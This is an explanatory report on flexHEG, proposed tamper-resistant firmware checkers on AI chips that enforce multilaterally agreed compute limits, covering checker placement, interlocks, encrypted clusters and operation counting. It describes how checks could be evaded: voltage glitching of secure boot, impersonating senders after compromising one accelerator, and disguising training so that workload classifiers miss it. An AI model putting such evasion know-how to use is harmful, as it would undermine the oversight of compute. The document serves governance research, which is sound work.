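# Updatable firmware that checks AI chips against internationally agreed rules: design options and open problems

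## The proposal and the ideas needed to follow it

Updatable rule-checking firmware is a proposed security layer for the chips that train and run AI models. Each chip would come with a small trusted processor, called the checker. Its built-in program would test the chip's work against a set of rules and could stop work that breaks them. The rules could change after the chip leaves the factory, but only if several governments, or other parties to an agreement, sign the change. The best-developed design of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. No AI chip in use today has a checker controlled by several parties in this way.

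States that compete over AI may each be willing to accept a limit if their rivals accept it too, but there is no inspector whom all of them would trust inside their data centres. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the chips themselves to verify compliance instead.

### Three blocs and a limit

Suppose that three blocs of states, A, B and C, agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations without their approval. An operation is one addition or multiplication of two numbers (a floating-point operation, or FLOP), and the total used in training is a common, rough measure of a model's scale. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties starting at 10^25 operations (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second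 (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). At that rate, one chip would take about 1,600 years to reach the blocs' limit, and 20,000 chips would take about a month.

A company in bloc B now starts a large training run. Its software splits the job among thousands of accelerators, the chips built for this kind of arithmetic. Each accelerator's data and instructions pass through its checker first. The checkers count the operations that have gone into the model and send the tally along whenever data moves between accelerators. Below 10^26 operations, the job runs as it would on any other chip. If the tally reaches that limit and the company has no approval, the checkers cut off the data and the run halts.

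A year later the blocs decide that the limit of 10^26 is too high and lower it to 10^25. They write the new limit into a rule set, which is a file of machine-readable rules together with the code that tests them. Each bloc signs the file, and data-centre operators load it onto their machines. Every checker verifies the signatures, confirms that enough blocs have signed (the blocs must agree beforehand how many are enough), and applies the lower limit from then on. Nobody has to open a server or replace a chip. If bloc A had sent out the file with only its own signature, the checkers would have rejected it.

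### Firmware, hashes, signatures and the root of trust

Firmware is the low-level code that operates a device. Several components of an accelerator usually have their own firmware. Owners can freely replace ordinary software, but many devices run only firmware that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature, a safeguard known as secure boot. This makes firmware a better place for rules than ordinary software. The flexHEG design keeps secure boot but changes whose signatures the device accepts.

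The signatures use two pieces of cryptography. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always produces the same hash, and even the smallest edit produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash can identify the file.

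Public-key signatures use a pair of keys, which are large numbers that a computer generates together. Bloc A keeps its private key secret and publishes its public key. It uses the private key to compute a signature on the hash of the new rule file. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches that hash and came from the holder of the private key, but cannot use the public key to make a new signature. A chip that stores A's public key can therefore check the file without contacting A. The file can arrive over the internet or on a memory stick from an untrusted courier, because a forged or altered file fails the check. For several parties, the chip stores several public keys and accepts an update once it has valid signatures from at least k of the n authorised signers, or approvers. With A, B and C as approvers, n is three.

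All this assumes that the chip performs the test and stores the right public keys. When the chip powers on, a small piece of fixed code uses keys that the manufacturer set in the silicon to check the signature on the first layer of firmware before that layer may run. The first layer then checks the next. Users have to trust the fixed code without proof because no earlier code checks it, so engineers call it the root of trust.

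Parts of the proposal are already on the market. Ansari describes the H100 as having a root of trust in keys that Nvidia fuses onto the chip, secure boot, and attestation, in which the device signs a statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. The proposal differs in who controls the firmware. At present the manufacturer signs it, and no group of governments has a say.

### Verifying past use and enforcing limits on future use

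Bloc B could use a checker to prove what it has done or to enforce limits on itself in advance. For proof, the checker records the accelerator's work and signs a statement such as "this model took fewer than 10^26 operations". The company can show the statement to blocs A and C without revealing how it built the model. The checker doesn't physically prevent the company from exceeding the limit, but if it does, it will have no statement to show, and the other blocs may suspect a violation. For enforcement, the checker blocks the forbidden run.

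Enforcement requires much more of the hardware than verification does. For verification, Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident casing sufficient, because an inspector can see afterwards that somebody has opened it. Evidence of tampering does not stop a state that no longer minds being caught, so enforcement needs a casing that responds to an intrusion by disabling the accelerator before the intruder can bypass the rules. Enforcement also makes updates harder. A chip that only produces evidence can stay on an old rule set, since its statements identify the version they refer to. If the chip has to enforce the latest limit, its owner must not be able to avoid a stricter rule by never installing it.

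Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a treaty is more likely to be stable if it relies on verification rather than enforcement, provided that verification really covers the risks that led to the agreement. If A learns that B has broken a verified limit, A can resume its own training at once, so B gains little by moving first. Under enforced rules, B might spend years secretly learning to defeat its checkers. A and C would then still be bound by the limit, and if a rule change required B's signature, B could withhold it and remain the only bloc free of the limit. The argument would fail if a few hours of unrestricted computing could bring a decisive advantage, since detection would then come too late. In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie did not find such a quick advantage particularly plausible.

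### From the 2024 memo to the 2025 reports

The proposal goes back to *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024), a short memo on the website of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It centers on a layer of "cryptographically certified firmware" that would check computations on the chip against rules from a multilateral decision process. The argument for checking in advance is that the law normally punishes violations after they happen, which may be too late if a single violation can cause a catastrophe.

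The memo sets two requirements. First, there must be no technically viable way to bypass the check and keep the chip usable, even by sophisticated physical tampering. Second, rule-makers must be as free as possible to change the rules "without retooling the hardware", so the checker has to be a general-purpose computer. The second requirement makes the first harder to meet. A fixed circuit that only counts operations has little for an attacker to exploit, but a processor that accepts new programs needs a way to receive them. Anyone who takes control of that update path can change the rules the chip enforces.

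Four functional layers are meant to satisfy both requirements:

- a secure processor, the checker itself, which analyses a computation and receives new firmware in periodic broadcasts under several signatures;
- compliance inputs, which supply the facts a rule may depend on: an interlock that all instructions must pass through, performance counters, authenticated messages from other checkers, a protected clock and, optionally, the chip's location;
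- tamper detection and on-device enforcement, for example a conductive mesh in the casing and a charge of nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuitry;
- an offline power source, because sensors without electricity cannot detect a drill. One alternative to a battery is a circuit that needs power to hold back the self-destruct mechanism, so that a power cut sets it off.

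The plan rated the individual mechanisms between 2 and 6 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, aimed for at least 7, and projected compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. It also suggested that local checking could make chip registries, location tracking and human inspections unnecessary.

James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple developed the idea in an interim report that same month and in three reports of April 2025 for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the April reports, they call the checker the "guarantee processor". It shares a secure enclosure with the accelerator and its memory, and sits between the accelerator and the outside world.

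The reports also gave up some of the memo's original promises. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), explains why early versions of the device probably couldn't enforce every rule by themselves in complete privacy. Some rules depend on things no chip can observe, such as whether a person searching for software flaws wants to repair them or exploit them. Complete trust in an untried device would also be unjustified, so inspectors would have to visit, and they would need a register of who owns the chips and where they are. The memo had hoped to avoid much of this. The reports therefore treat an enforced multilateral rule set as one configuration among several, with verification as a major alternative. The three blocs' limit is one of the easier rules to check, since the number of operations is a property of the computation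 itself.

### What the owner and the governing body can each rely on

In a February 2025 talk, Dalrymple, who developed the original concept, described what a device must do to count as a flexHEG. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) divides trust along three standard properties of information security. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read your data, integrity means that nobody else can tamper with it, and availability means that nobody can erase it or stop you from running a computation.

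The chip's owner must be able to rely on confidentiality and integrity whatever firmware arrives later. The governing body controls only availability. It can prevent certain computations from running, and must be able to rely on that power even if the owner has covert help from a foreign government. In return, the owner is guaranteed that any limit on availability must follow from a publicly disclosed policy, so the governing body has no hidden way to shut someone down. Parts of a policy may stay secret, such as the material for a security evaluation.

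In the example, bloc A may help stop a run in bloc B under a rule that everyone could read beforehand. It may not use the checker to copy or corrupt the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Corruption is a serious danger. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could plant a flaw that introduces unpredictable errors into a rival's work, much as the Stuxnet operation did.

Dalrymple also wants the device to work without sending anything out. A data centre could be cut off from all networks, or connect through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in one direction only, so that new rules could come in but no report could leave. This would protect the owner regardless of what future firmware does. Confidentiality "regardless of any future updates" is harder to guarantee with firmware alone, because it requires a bottom layer that no update can alter and a precise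 definition of what counts as spying. Petrie and colleagues doubt that early versions could have either.

### Covert and overt adversaries

How strong the checker must be depends on who is trying to defeat it. Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who cheat only if they can stay undetected, from overt ones, who are willing to break the rules openly.

In domestic oversight, the likely cheater is a company acting in secret. Each additional person involved could become a whistleblower, so the company would rely on a few trusted employees, a firmware flaw that could pass for an accident, or a handful of chips that it reports as lost. Such schemes can still come to involve many people, as when dozens of Volkswagen employees helped rig cars to pass emissions tests.

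In treaty verification, the adversaries are states. They too are covert adversaries, because open defiance would leave nothing to verify, but they can assign hundreds of specialists to evading the checks. They may also have helped design or manufacture the chip, which would have given them a chance to leave a weakness in it. Inspections and foreign intelligence services limit the risks they can take.

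Treaty enforcement also has to account for a party that defects openly. Bloc B could announce that it is leaving the agreement and assign thousands of engineers to unlock the accelerators it already owns. It would no longer need to hide the work, so its main concern would be the cost per chip. A firmware flaw might unlock the whole fleet, whereas a physical attack would have to be repeated on thousands or even millions of accelerators. Stealing a model's weights is different because compromising one device can be enough.

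Petrie and Aarne want circumvention to cost more than it brings in for most actors in most circumstances, which is a lower bar than the memo's first requirement. Even so, they think nation-states can probably defeat the best enclosures available now, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. Inspections could make up for weak enclosures in an agreement that only verifies compliance, but not in one that has to hold against an overt adversary.

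### How far the idea has come

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for AI governance and classed flexHEG as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties was rated lower, as "speculative", with no prototype at all. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) also describes enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals rather than chip designs that someone could build. Engineers have made small demonstrators, but not a complete system. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the American think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes a three-year programme of about $30 million to reach a mature prototype, which industry would then have to turn into a product.

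Petrie and Aarne estimated that accelerators with a built-in checker would displace older chips at the frontier of AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer starts work. If work started at the end of 2026, this would happen between 2030 and 2034. Add-on hardware for existing machines could be ready sooner but would offer weaker protection.

Even then, the checkers would govern only the chips that contain them. A secret data centre full of ordinary accelerators could break the blocs' limit without anyone tampering with a checker, so the blocs would also have to track new chips and find the existing ones, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out. The paper cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI could attribute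 about 1.1 million only to China as a whole. It attributed the rest to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners.

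## Where the checker sits and what it can see

To apply the limit of 10^26 operations, a checker must know how much work its accelerator has done and which other accelerators contributed to the same model. Petrie and Aarne list five kinds of data that could help:

- Memory: an accelerator keeps a model's weights and intermediate results in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips next to the processor. Reading them lets a checker confirm claims about the model's architecture and take snapshots for a later audit.
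- Instructions: work reaches the accelerator as kernels, small programs that each carry out a step such as multiplying two matrices. They are good evidence only if the accelerator really executes what it receives.
- Performance counters: circuits on the chip count operations, memory accesses and data transfers. The H100 already has them, but Ansari considers them the weakest basis for checking an adversary, because engineers built them for debugging and firmware can access them.
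- Power: nobody can easily falsify electricity use without physically modifying the hardware. On its own it can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation.
- Network traffic: seen in isolation, every accelerator may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The traffic shows which ones are working together.

To hide a training run, an owner has to falsify all the sources of information available to the checker consistently, so more sources make a better check. The number of sources depends mostly on where the checker sits.

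### Six possible places

The table compares the main options. The timings are Petrie and Aarne's, counted from the start of a serious development effort.

| Place | What it observes | Whose help it needs | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software in a protected part of the host computer | Code and data sent to the accelerator | Data-centre operator | Almost at once |
| Firmware on processors inside the GPU | Kernels, memory, state of the chip | GPU manufacturer | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
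| Replaced network card | Traffic between servers, possibly memory | Card maker and data-centre operator | 2–4 years if integration is easy |
| Server management module | Power use, possibly memory | Data-centre operator | No separate estimate, but relatively easy to swap |
| Memory with its own logic | Weights and other working data | Memory makers and accelerator designers | Once such memory is on the market |
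| Dedicated block or chiplet | Potentially all five kinds of data | Accelerator designer | 1–4 years to reach new designs |

Running the checker in software is the quickest option. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that the processor encrypts and isolates so that even the machine's administrator cannot read or change its contents. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are building training records this way. Keys inside the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software that starts up, and a temporary key then signs the code and data that this software loads. The record is hard to forge, but a developer can avoid it by starting the machine with different software, so this option can support verification but not enforcement. Researchers have also repeatedly broken such environments without physical access to the machine, which owners have. Ansari cites Foreshadow and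 Plundervolt, two attacks on Intel's SGX.

The 2025 reports are out of date on how far this protection extends. When they were written, Nvidia's version, called confidential computing, did not cover workloads spread across several GPUs, and Ansari still described it that way in April 2026. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran training and inference in confidential mode on eight B200s, from the generation after the H100, with encrypted links between them. Nvidia has since extended the protected area to a whole rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs and their CPUs in one trusted execution environment. The company lists the platform's chips as in full production. But a frontier training run needs many racks, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers.

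Firmware inside the GPU would bring the checker much closer to the computation it checks. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processor cores for managing the chip. Some of them power the GPU System Processor, which can reach everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers, and receives the host computer's commands. A check there could therefore examine kernels before they run. Counting only the commands could undercount the kernels, because programmers can bundle many kernels into one submission. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a single bundle replaced about 180 separate launches.

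The signals a checker reads here stay within one piece of silicon, where they are hard to falsify. But the GPU's manufacturer would have to sign the firmware, and outsiders would struggle to confirm what it does on a proprietary chip. Secure boot also has a known physical weakness. An attacker can replace the firmware and disturb the supply voltage just as the boot code checks the signature. If the chip isn't protected against such glitches, the check can pass by mistake.

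Petrie and Aarne think the network interface card, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre, is the most promising component for outside developers to modify. Traffic between servers has to pass through the card, so a checker there can observe and block that traffic. The card can also read the GPU's memory directly. It can be replaced, too. Amazon fits its own cards to Nvidia's racks and already uses network cards to isolate its cloud customers from one another. But other large operators have their own protocols and network hardware, which would be costly to replace.

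Network cards have improved considerably since those reports, which specified a card with a general-purpose processor, secure boot and encryption at 800 or 1,600 gigabits a second. Nvidia's BlueField-4 has 64 general-purpose cores and encrypts 800 gigabits a second. It also provides a "trusted control point" that works independently of the host's software, but this belongs to whoever runs the data centre, and rival states cannot inspect its design. Separate cards, the ConnectX-9s, supply each Rubin GPU with 1,600 gigabits a second of network bandwidth. A checker running on the BlueField-4 would have to control those cards as well.

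A network card also cannot monitor data that stays inside the rack, where GPUs communicate over NVLink, Nvidia's fast direct connection. This blind spot has grown. At Nvidia's rated speed for 4-bit training, the 72 GPUs in one rack perform about 2.5 × 10^18 operations a second. They would need about 15 months to reach 10^26 operations, but only 46 days to reach the lower limit of 10^25 that the blocs adopt a year later. A company could complete such a run without sending any intermediate results through a network card. The checker would have to treat the rack as one large accelerator and get its operation count from a source other than the network card. Petrie and colleagues allow for one checker to cover several chips in the same enclosure.

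A server's management module is easier to replace because it plugs in and is less important for performance. It already has access to power readings and might also be able to read the GPU's memory over PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's components. But it is not on the main data path, and its memory readings pass through several other parts that a skilled attacker could alter, so an owner could feed false data to it more easily than to a network card. Confidential mode also currently prevents both devices from reading GPU memory directly, as it does for any outside device. TDISP, a newer standard for admitting devices to the protected area, could restore this access, and Nvidia lists it among Rubin's features.

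A checker would be harder to deceive if it ran on logic inside the memory. Every leading accelerator uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and few companies can make it. A processor inside the memory could take snapshots, or repeat a random sample of calculations to confirm that the accelerator did them as claimed. This design would also transfer more easily from one kind of accelerator to another. In April 2025, however, HBM had little or no programmable logic, although Samsung and SK Hynix were trying to add some.

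A dedicated block on the accelerator's die offers the best combination of access and security. An attacker would have to alter signals inside the chip, and nobody could divert finished accelerators before the checker is installed. The block could have an open design even if the rest of the chip stayed secret. The checker could also be a chiplet, a small separate die in the same package. Either way, the accelerator's designer has to cooperate years in advance, and existing chips would not be covered.

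Ansari also describes a design that spreads 10,000 tiny security blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors. Together they would take up at most half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one processor, but no single casing would protect them all. The blocks are also built only to check licences, so they could not take on new kinds of rules, which the checker is meant to do.

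### The interlock

A checker that only takes measurements depends on the accuracy of those measurements. The interlock from the 2024 memo also controls what reaches the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne extend it from instructions to all data entering or leaving. In the example, it would work as follows:

1. Data or a kernel for one of the company's accelerators arrives at the secure enclosure in encrypted form.
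2. The interlock decrypts it, confirms that an approved sender produced it, and holds it in a buffer, a small temporary store.
3. The checker reads what it needs from the buffer, such as the sender's tally of operations.
4. If the rules allow it, the interlock passes the material on. Otherwise it keeps it back, and the accelerator has nothing to work on.
5. The accelerator's results go into an outgoing buffer. The checker adds the new tally, and the interlock encrypts both for approved recipients.

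This arrangement lets the blocs treat the accelerator as a black box, so the designer doesn't have to share its circuit diagrams. Even if the chip has a hidden function, that function's results can leave only through the interlock. The same design could fit accelerators from several companies with fewer changes than a checker that depends on each chip's internals.

The black-box approach monitors only what enters and leaves, so it cannot measure how much work happens in between. To estimate the number of operations, the interlock still needs counters, kernels or power readings, or a deliberately high figure based on the chip's top speed.

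An interlock could be a block on the die, a chiplet, part of the memory, or an external relay. The closer it is to the processor, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, compared with 900 over NVLink and 128 over PCIe. An interlock on the memory path would need more than 20 times the capacity of one on PCIe, and any delay it added would stall the processor far more often. The memory-path interlock might also need an upgrade with each new generation of chips. A simpler version could read the buffer and leave encryption to other hardware, though the checker should still control the keys.

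In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) class flexHEG as an off-chip network tap because it can intercept data without relying on the accelerator's own security features. They judge that built-in features offer the most insight into what a chip is doing but leave the verifier dependent on suppliers it may not trust. Some taps could be fitted to existing chips, but the strongest would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. The tap can also sit at the edge of the data centre, as in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026).

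### Forming an encrypted cluster

The checkers in a training run have to recognise one another and exchange data that outsiders can neither read nor alter. Petrie and Aarne propose a protocol in seven steps:

1. The company's software declares which accelerators will send data to which others. Each device has a unique identifier.
2. Every checker works out from this declaration which devices its own accelerator will send data to.
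3. It obtains their public keys. It can ask an external governance service, which approves the connections and may limit their bandwidth or duration, or it can look up the keys in a local table.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption hardware on its outgoing path.
5. It encrypts the session key separately with each recipient's public key and sends out the results.
6. The recipients decrypt the session key with their private keys. They can also check whether they have permission to communicate with that sender.
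7. They load the session keys they have accepted into the hardware on their incoming paths and can now decrypt the data.

The devices need the slow public-key cryptography only at the start. After that, they use AES-GCM, a fast method in which sender and recipient share the same key. It hides the data and reveals changes to it. An accelerator outside the approved group receives only unreadable data, so the blocs could also use the protocol to cap the number of accelerators in a run. If they choose the governance service in step 3, they learn about every cluster before it starts work. Choosing the local table instead gives the company more privacy.

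Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients because accelerators often send the same data to many others during AI training. The sender encrypts the data once, and every recipient can decrypt it. If all 20,000 accelerators in a cluster communicated directly, they would need 20,000 session keys. Using a separate key for each pair of sender and recipient would raise the number to about 400 million, and each sender would have to encrypt the same data again for every recipient.

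The saving makes every recipient a security risk, because with AES-GCM the key that decrypts a sender's data can also produce valid messages in that sender's name. If bloc B broke open a single accelerator, it could read everything that its sources send to the rest of the cluster, impersonate them and pass on a false operation count. As a partial remedy, senders could occasionally sign a hash of their past transmissions with their private keys, which recipients do not have. This would expose forged messages afterwards, but it would not stop anyone from reading the data. AES-GCM also needs a fresh number, called a nonce, for each message. The hardware must prevent a nonce from being used twice under the same key, since this can allow an attacker to work out secret key material.

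Some network switches add up results from many accelerators while forwarding data, which can halve the traffic in some operations. A switch must be able to read the numbers to add them, so it would need its own checker and a place in the cluster. Confidential mode on the B200 already rules out one such shortcut, in which a switch copies a message to many GPUs.

### What encryption costs

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting and authenticating NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing capacity. AES with a 256-bit key applies 14 rounds of about four operations each, which they round to 50 operations per byte. Authentication adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. They multiply this by the bandwidth of each connection and divide by the H100's speed of 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second. For NVLink, the calculation is 900 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15).

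| Connection | H100, bytes per second | Encryption, operations per second | Share of H100's capacity | Rubin GPU, bytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 × 10^9 | 9.6 × 10^12 | 0.5% | 256 × 10^9 |
| NVLink | 900 × 10^9 | 6.8 × 10^13 | 3% | 3,600 × 10^9 |
| Memory | 3,000 × 10^9 | 2.3 × 10^14 | 11% | 22,000 × 10^9 |

The printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but its result of 0.5% is correct for 128 gigabytes a second. The percentages are a rough guide to how much power and chip area encryption would use. In practice, dedicated circuits would do the encryption.

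An interlock on the memory path of a Rubin GPU has to handle seven times as much data as one on an H100, while an interlock on PCIe has to handle twice as much. Encrypting all of one Rubin GPU's memory traffic would take about 1.7 × 10^15 operations a second. That is more than four-fifths of an H100's entire capacity, but a far smaller share of Rubin's, because Rubin is much faster at arithmetic.

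The estimate also leaves out delay, which matters more than arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads on the same server with confidential mode on and off. Calculations inside the GPU hardly slowed down, but encrypted NVLink lost 10 to 18% of its bandwidth, and small transfers between GPUs took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Training on eight GPUs took 11 to 13% longer in two configurations and 24% longer in another that used 8-bit numbers. Well-configured inference lost only 1 to 3%, although unmodified software could lose 30 to 40%.

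Petrie and Aarne roughly guessed that AI developers might accept an overhead of 1 to 2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support. Encryption alone slows training on the B200 by more than the 5% they guessed for regulation, even without a checker examining the data. An interlock designed for the purpose could be faster. In April 2026, Ansari called the overhead of passing all of a chip's data through a checker an open engineering question, and the B200 measurements resolve only part of it.

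Connections between servers may be even slower. With confidential mode on, a B200's network card can't exchange data directly with GPU memory, so the data has to go through the CPU. In the tests, one CPU core handled the encryption for each GPU at about 10 gigabytes a second, and adding more cores did not help. An interlock would need dedicated encryption hardware to avoid such a bottleneck.

### How long replacement would take

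Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in checkers would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier. They allow 1 to 4 years to add the checker to all leading accelerator designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new chips launch for the previous generation to stop being useful for frontier development. The second range is based on Epoch AI's data on installed Nvidia chips.

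The design period is less certain than the replacement period because Nvidia does not publish its engineering schedules. The estimate for the replacement period depends on the world's stock of computing power growing as fast as before. If growth slows, older chips will remain important for longer. Ansari cites a similar estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread use.

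Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the second half of the decade. Much of that construction will now go ahead without built-in checkers. Old chips can still pose a risk after newer ones overtake them. Nvidia calculates that 16,000 Rubin GPUs could train a model of 10 trillion parameters in a month, which would take 64,000 Blackwells. A company with enough of the older chips could still do it, at a higher cost. The blocs' limit is a fixed number of operations, so unchecked chips could still reach it long after the best developers had replaced theirs. To cover those chips, the blocs would need an add-on checker, such as a new network card.

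## Turning a rule into a check

A checker can apply the blocs' limit of 10^26 operations only if the rule set defines which operations belong to the same model, whether a calculation with 4-bit numbers counts as much as one with 16-bit numbers, and whether answering customers' questions with a finished model counts at all. The checker then has to establish the relevant facts from the data it can observe.

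Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to turn a rule into a check: keep logs for auditors, classify workloads automatically, make developers declare their computations, or let them use the accelerator only through a restricted programming framework. The methods differ mainly in how much a company has to reveal and how easily it can evade the check.

### Logs and classifiers

With logs, people judge whether a rule was broken. The checker takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments and stores a hash of each one. At an audit, the company hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how one snapshot led to the next. The snapshots must match the stored hashes.

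The auditors get strong evidence, but they also get to see the model, and bloc B is unlikely to show its best model to auditors from A and C. As a compromise, the device could keep logs for use only after an incident, or auditors could receive the logs after a delay, when the secrets in them are less valuable. Auditors can also make mistakes. A company could design a forbidden workload to look innocent, and skilled engineers might need a long time to notice, especially if every developer builds its models differently.

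An automatic classifier reveals much less, because it runs locally and only its verdict has to leave the data centre. It sorts workloads by general patterns, such as power use, memory use and traffic between accelerators. It could test claims that matter to the blocs. For example, a company might say that it uses 80% of its data centre to serve customers and 20% for training, when the whole site is training one model.

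*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that distinguishes training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. It was 98.2% accurate and mistook 3.06% of the other work for training. Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises and improving the classifier. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% against types of disguise missing from its training data, but fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases.

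A false-positive rate of 3% is high for a large site. If 20,000 accelerators were only serving customers, about 600 of them would be wrongly flagged as training at any moment. The experiment also assumed that the owner could not falsify the readings, which a real checker would have to ensure.

An outside probe makes falsification harder. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200 and separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways to disguise training as inference, which slowed the training by 28 to 69%. When they trained a classifier on three of the disguises and tested it on the fourth, it caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases.

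The exception was a disguise that hides brief updates to a small set of added weights among long stretches of inference. The classifier caught it only 48 to 88% of the time. Gargiulo and Kulp raised the detection rate to at least 98% by adding a rule that looks for a characteristic dip in power. But they wrote that rule after studying the disguise, so the figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would detect one they hadn't studied.

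A probe can also check whether the current matches the workload the operator has declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), this method raised false alarms on 0.6% of readings from declared text generation. The test covered less than half an hour of monitoring, so the rate in long-term use could be quite different.

An owner who has a copy of the classifier can keep changing a forbidden workload until it passes. The blocs could try to keep the classifier secret, but hiding it from states is difficult, and some agreements would require it to be public. Petrie and Aarne suggest running improved classifiers on old logs, so that a covert adversary would have to fool future versions as well. A language model running on local hardware could also review the logs. False alarms can also harm privacy, because a company may have to reveal its real workload to clear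 itself. It might avoid this by writing a small, harmless program that sets off the same alarm.

### Declared computations and restricted frameworks

A more exact method requires the company to declare its computation as a compute graph, a record of every operation, the data it used and the data it produced. An entry might record that an accelerator multiplied matrix P by matrix Q and sent the result to another accelerator. Much of the blocs' rule can then be checked by arithmetic. Multiplying a matrix of m rows and n columns by one of n rows and p columns takes about 2mnp operations, because each of the mp numbers in the result requires n multiplications and about as many additions. For two matrices of 10,000 by 10,000, that is about 2 × 10^12 operations.

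With a static declaration, the company submits the whole graph in advance. The checker can reject a forbidden run before it starts, and during an allowed run it only has to confirm that the accelerator follows the plan. This works for programs whose steps are fixed, but it does not work well for mixture-of-experts models, which now include most frontier models. These models send each piece of text to a few of their many sub-networks, and which ones they use depends on the data.

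With a dynamic declaration, the software reports each operation as the accelerator performs it. The checker verifies the reports, adds them to the graph and regularly tests the graph against the rules. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator running 10 kernels a second, each described in one kilobyte, would add 10 kilobytes a second to the log. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would produce a gigabyte a second, and a million would produce more than a solid-state drive can write. At 1,000 kernels a second, these rates would be a hundred times higher. No single checker could hold the whole graph of a large run, so each would have to analyse its own part and pass on a summary.

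The declarations can stay inside the secure enclosure, so this method protects secrets better than an audit. Its errors come mainly from false declarations, checks made at the wrong moment, and data inside the accelerator that the checker cannot read. Petrie and Aarne consider dynamic logging the most valuable research goal. They estimate that a description language and its checking system would take about 20 person-years to develop, and that tools to translate existing kernels would take another four.

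A restricted framework prevents some violations rather than detecting them. Developers can use the accelerator only through an approved set of functions. The function that starts a training run might require the model's size and the amount of data as inputs, calculate the number of operations from them, and block the run if that number is above the limit. The framework could also leave out loops whose number of iterations depends on the data.

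This causes few false alarms, and the company doesn't have to show its program to anyone outside. But developers have to adapt their code, and a new training technique may need a function that the framework lacks. Building the framework from existing software such as PyTorch would save work, but PyTorch's programmers did not write it to withstand attacks by its own users, and one overlooked function could let a forbidden run pass the check.

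### Counting operations across a cluster

Petrie and Aarne work out the check for a limit on operations in the most detail. They assume that each checker can already count or estimate the operations of its own accelerator. The remaining problem is to combine thousands of local counts into one figure for a model:

1. The company switches every accelerator off, for long enough that its memory loses all data, and then on again.
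2. Each checker generates a new session identifier and starts a log with a single entry, its own count, at zero.
3. When an accelerator sends data to another, its checker puts the whole log in front of the data.
4. The receiving checker goes through that log source by source. It adds any source missing from its own log. If both logs contain a source, it keeps the higher count.
5. The sum of all the counts in a log is the number of operations that could have influenced the data on that accelerator.

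L(s) is the receiver's count for source s, and M(s) is the sender's. The receiver replaces each L(s) with max(L(s), M(s)), treating a missing entry as zero. The total is the sum of L(s) over all sources. Taking the maximum is safe because a source's count can only rise during a session, so the higher of two counts for the same source is the later one and already includes the lower one.

A single running total would be simpler, but it would count some work twice. For example, if accelerator X performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to Y, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back to X, then X's total would include the first 2,000 operations twice.

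| Step | Single running total | One count per source |
|---|---|---|
| X performs 2,000 operations | X has 2,000 | X's log: X 2,000 |
| Y receives the result and performs 1,000 | Y has 2,000 + 1,000 = 3,000 | Y's log: X 2,000, Y 1,000 |
| X receives Y's result | X has 2,000 + 3,000 = 5,000 | X's log: X 2,000, Y 1,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 3,000 |

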